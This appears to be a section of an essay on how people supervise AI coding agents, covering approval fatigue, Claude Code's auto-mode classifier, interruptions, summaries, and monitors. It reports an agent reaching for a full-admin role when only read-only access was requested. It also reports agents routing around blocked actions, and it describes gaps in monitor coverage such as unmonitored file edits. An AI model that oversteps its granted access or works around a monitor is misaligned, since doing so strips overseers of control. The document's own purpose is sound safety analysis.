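The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89%. Using both would have caught only six more commands than the classifier alone. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The requests had become like an alarm that is nearly always false. The EU AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to stop them. The testers had that power too, but seldom used it against dangerous commands.

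The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer and may have been less careful. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a useless classifier that blocked every command would be credited with catching every dangerous one. And Anthropic published the results to support a decision about its own product.

In the commentary *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests do not keep people safe, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. Willison also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode stops attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads.

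Data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so people who approved commands by hand may have been doing riskier work.

### Interrupting and reading

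Supervisors can also let an agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong. Anthropic measured both habits in Claude Code before auto mode became the default. A turn here is the work the agent does between receiving a message and stopping.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| sessions with every action approved automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
| turns that the user interrupted | 5% | about 9% |

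Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, and the new strategy would resemble how pilots supervise an autopilot. But an agent that does not stop for approval also gives its user more opportunities to interrupt. And people who kept using the product for hundreds of sessions may have differed all along from those who gave up.

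Users often interrupted the agent for reasons other than catching errors. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps a supervisor who is not watching. But an agent can ask only about doubts it detects, much as a car can report only the limits it detects. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

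None of these figures shows how much people read. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe two small studies that give more direct evidence. In interviews for one, 17 developers said they supervised agents with spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full reviews. In the other, researchers observed four software engineers, who became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details of the agent's output.

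### Do traces and explanations help people catch errors?

The few experiments with AI agents are not encouraging. In three user studies summarised by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found basic action logs cumbersome for checking an agent's work. The interface they then designed to help people find errors improved participants' confidence more than their accuracy. A more transparent display in the vehicle-choosing experiments also raised trust without helping people reject more bad advice. If supervisors become more confident but no more accurate, they may check the agent's work less next time.

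One experiment compared ways of supervising agents that operate a computer. The method affected how many problematic actions people encountered more than their ability to correct them. If that holds more widely, designers may gain more by preventing problematic actions than by helping supervisors correct them.

Woods cites a study in which AI assistance helped or harmed people depending on how difficult the problem was, and the AI's explanations did not improve the joint performance of the person and the AI. These results come from different tasks and kinds of explanation, and none of them rules out a better design. For instance, marking claims that the log does not support would direct the supervisor's attention to a particular error, which the supervisor would otherwise have to find in a full trace.

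### One supervisor and many agents

Even a careful supervisor runs out of time to check agents' work as the number of agents grows. If a developer runs ten agents and each takes 59 actions, spending ten seconds checking each action would take about 98 minutes. Spending a minute reading each agent's summary instead would take 10 minutes, but with a hundred agents, even the summaries would take 100 minutes.

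Agents are also working alone for longer. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, and calls human review a bottleneck once sessions last hours or run in parallel.

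Anthropic estimated that people were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex. Supervisors are therefore less likely to follow complex tasks step by step. If the agent fails, a supervisor who has not followed the task has to take it over, like Bainbridge's operators who had no time to get a feel for the process.

Summaries reduce reading, but someone or something has to choose what they include. A more useful summary would start with the exceptions: planned steps the agent skipped, results it did not verify and actions a monitor blocked. Software could extract much of this from the log instead of relying on the agent to report it. Starting with exceptions is close to Miller's proposal that a machine should mainly report departures from an agreed plan.

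### Monitors that watch agents

A monitoring model can check every action without getting tired. The auto mode classifier caught the same share of dangerous commands regardless of session length. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked the action, which a hurried person could easily have approved.

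However, monitoring can hide trouble as well as stop it. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually finds another way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking for manual approval. If the supervisor has not noticed the earlier blocks, this is another case of silent compensation. Showing a count of blocked actions, and making it more prominent as it nears the limit, would give the supervisor time to find out what was wrong. This would be easy to build because the software already has to count the blocks.

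Monitors can share the weaknesses of the agents they watch. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to judge agents' claims, and it judged them too generously. That model belonged to the same family as most of the agents. They did not test whether this caused the leniency, but other researchers have found that language models can favour their own output. Two similar models might therefore agree and both be wrong, as the two position estimates on the *Royal Majesty* were.

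Outside testing can find some of the attacks that a monitor misses. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic used some of these to improve the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. In a set that Anthropic had never seen, it caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. These rates apply to deliberately difficult attacks, not to ordinary work.

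Woods generalizes from the eighteen aviation cases that people have new observability needs when they monitor automation that monitors other automation. The supervisor of an agent with a monitor needs to know what the monitor checks, what it cannot detect and whether it is working. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test that used deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that auto mode missed considerably more than Anthropic had reported, particularly because it did not monitor file edits. A developer who assumed that auto mode's classifier checked everything would have trusted it too much on file edits.

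### Translating internal activity into text

A language model represents words internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a method for translating these numbers into readable text. In principle, this could reveal what a model leaves out of its written reasoning. For example, *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that the translations suggested Claude recognised 26% of the problems in a standard coding set as a test.

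According to the same commentary, the translations can contain false claims and depend on which layer of the model researchers examine. Investigators therefore have to confirm a recurring theme by other means before treating it as a finding. Training could also spoil this source of information, as the accidental penalty did at Google. If developers rewarded a model for activations that translated into harmless text, the translations might look harmless even when the model's behaviour was not.

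Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools of this kind on its products. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now they can supplement the log and the written reasoning, but a supervisor still has to check each warning against what the agent did.
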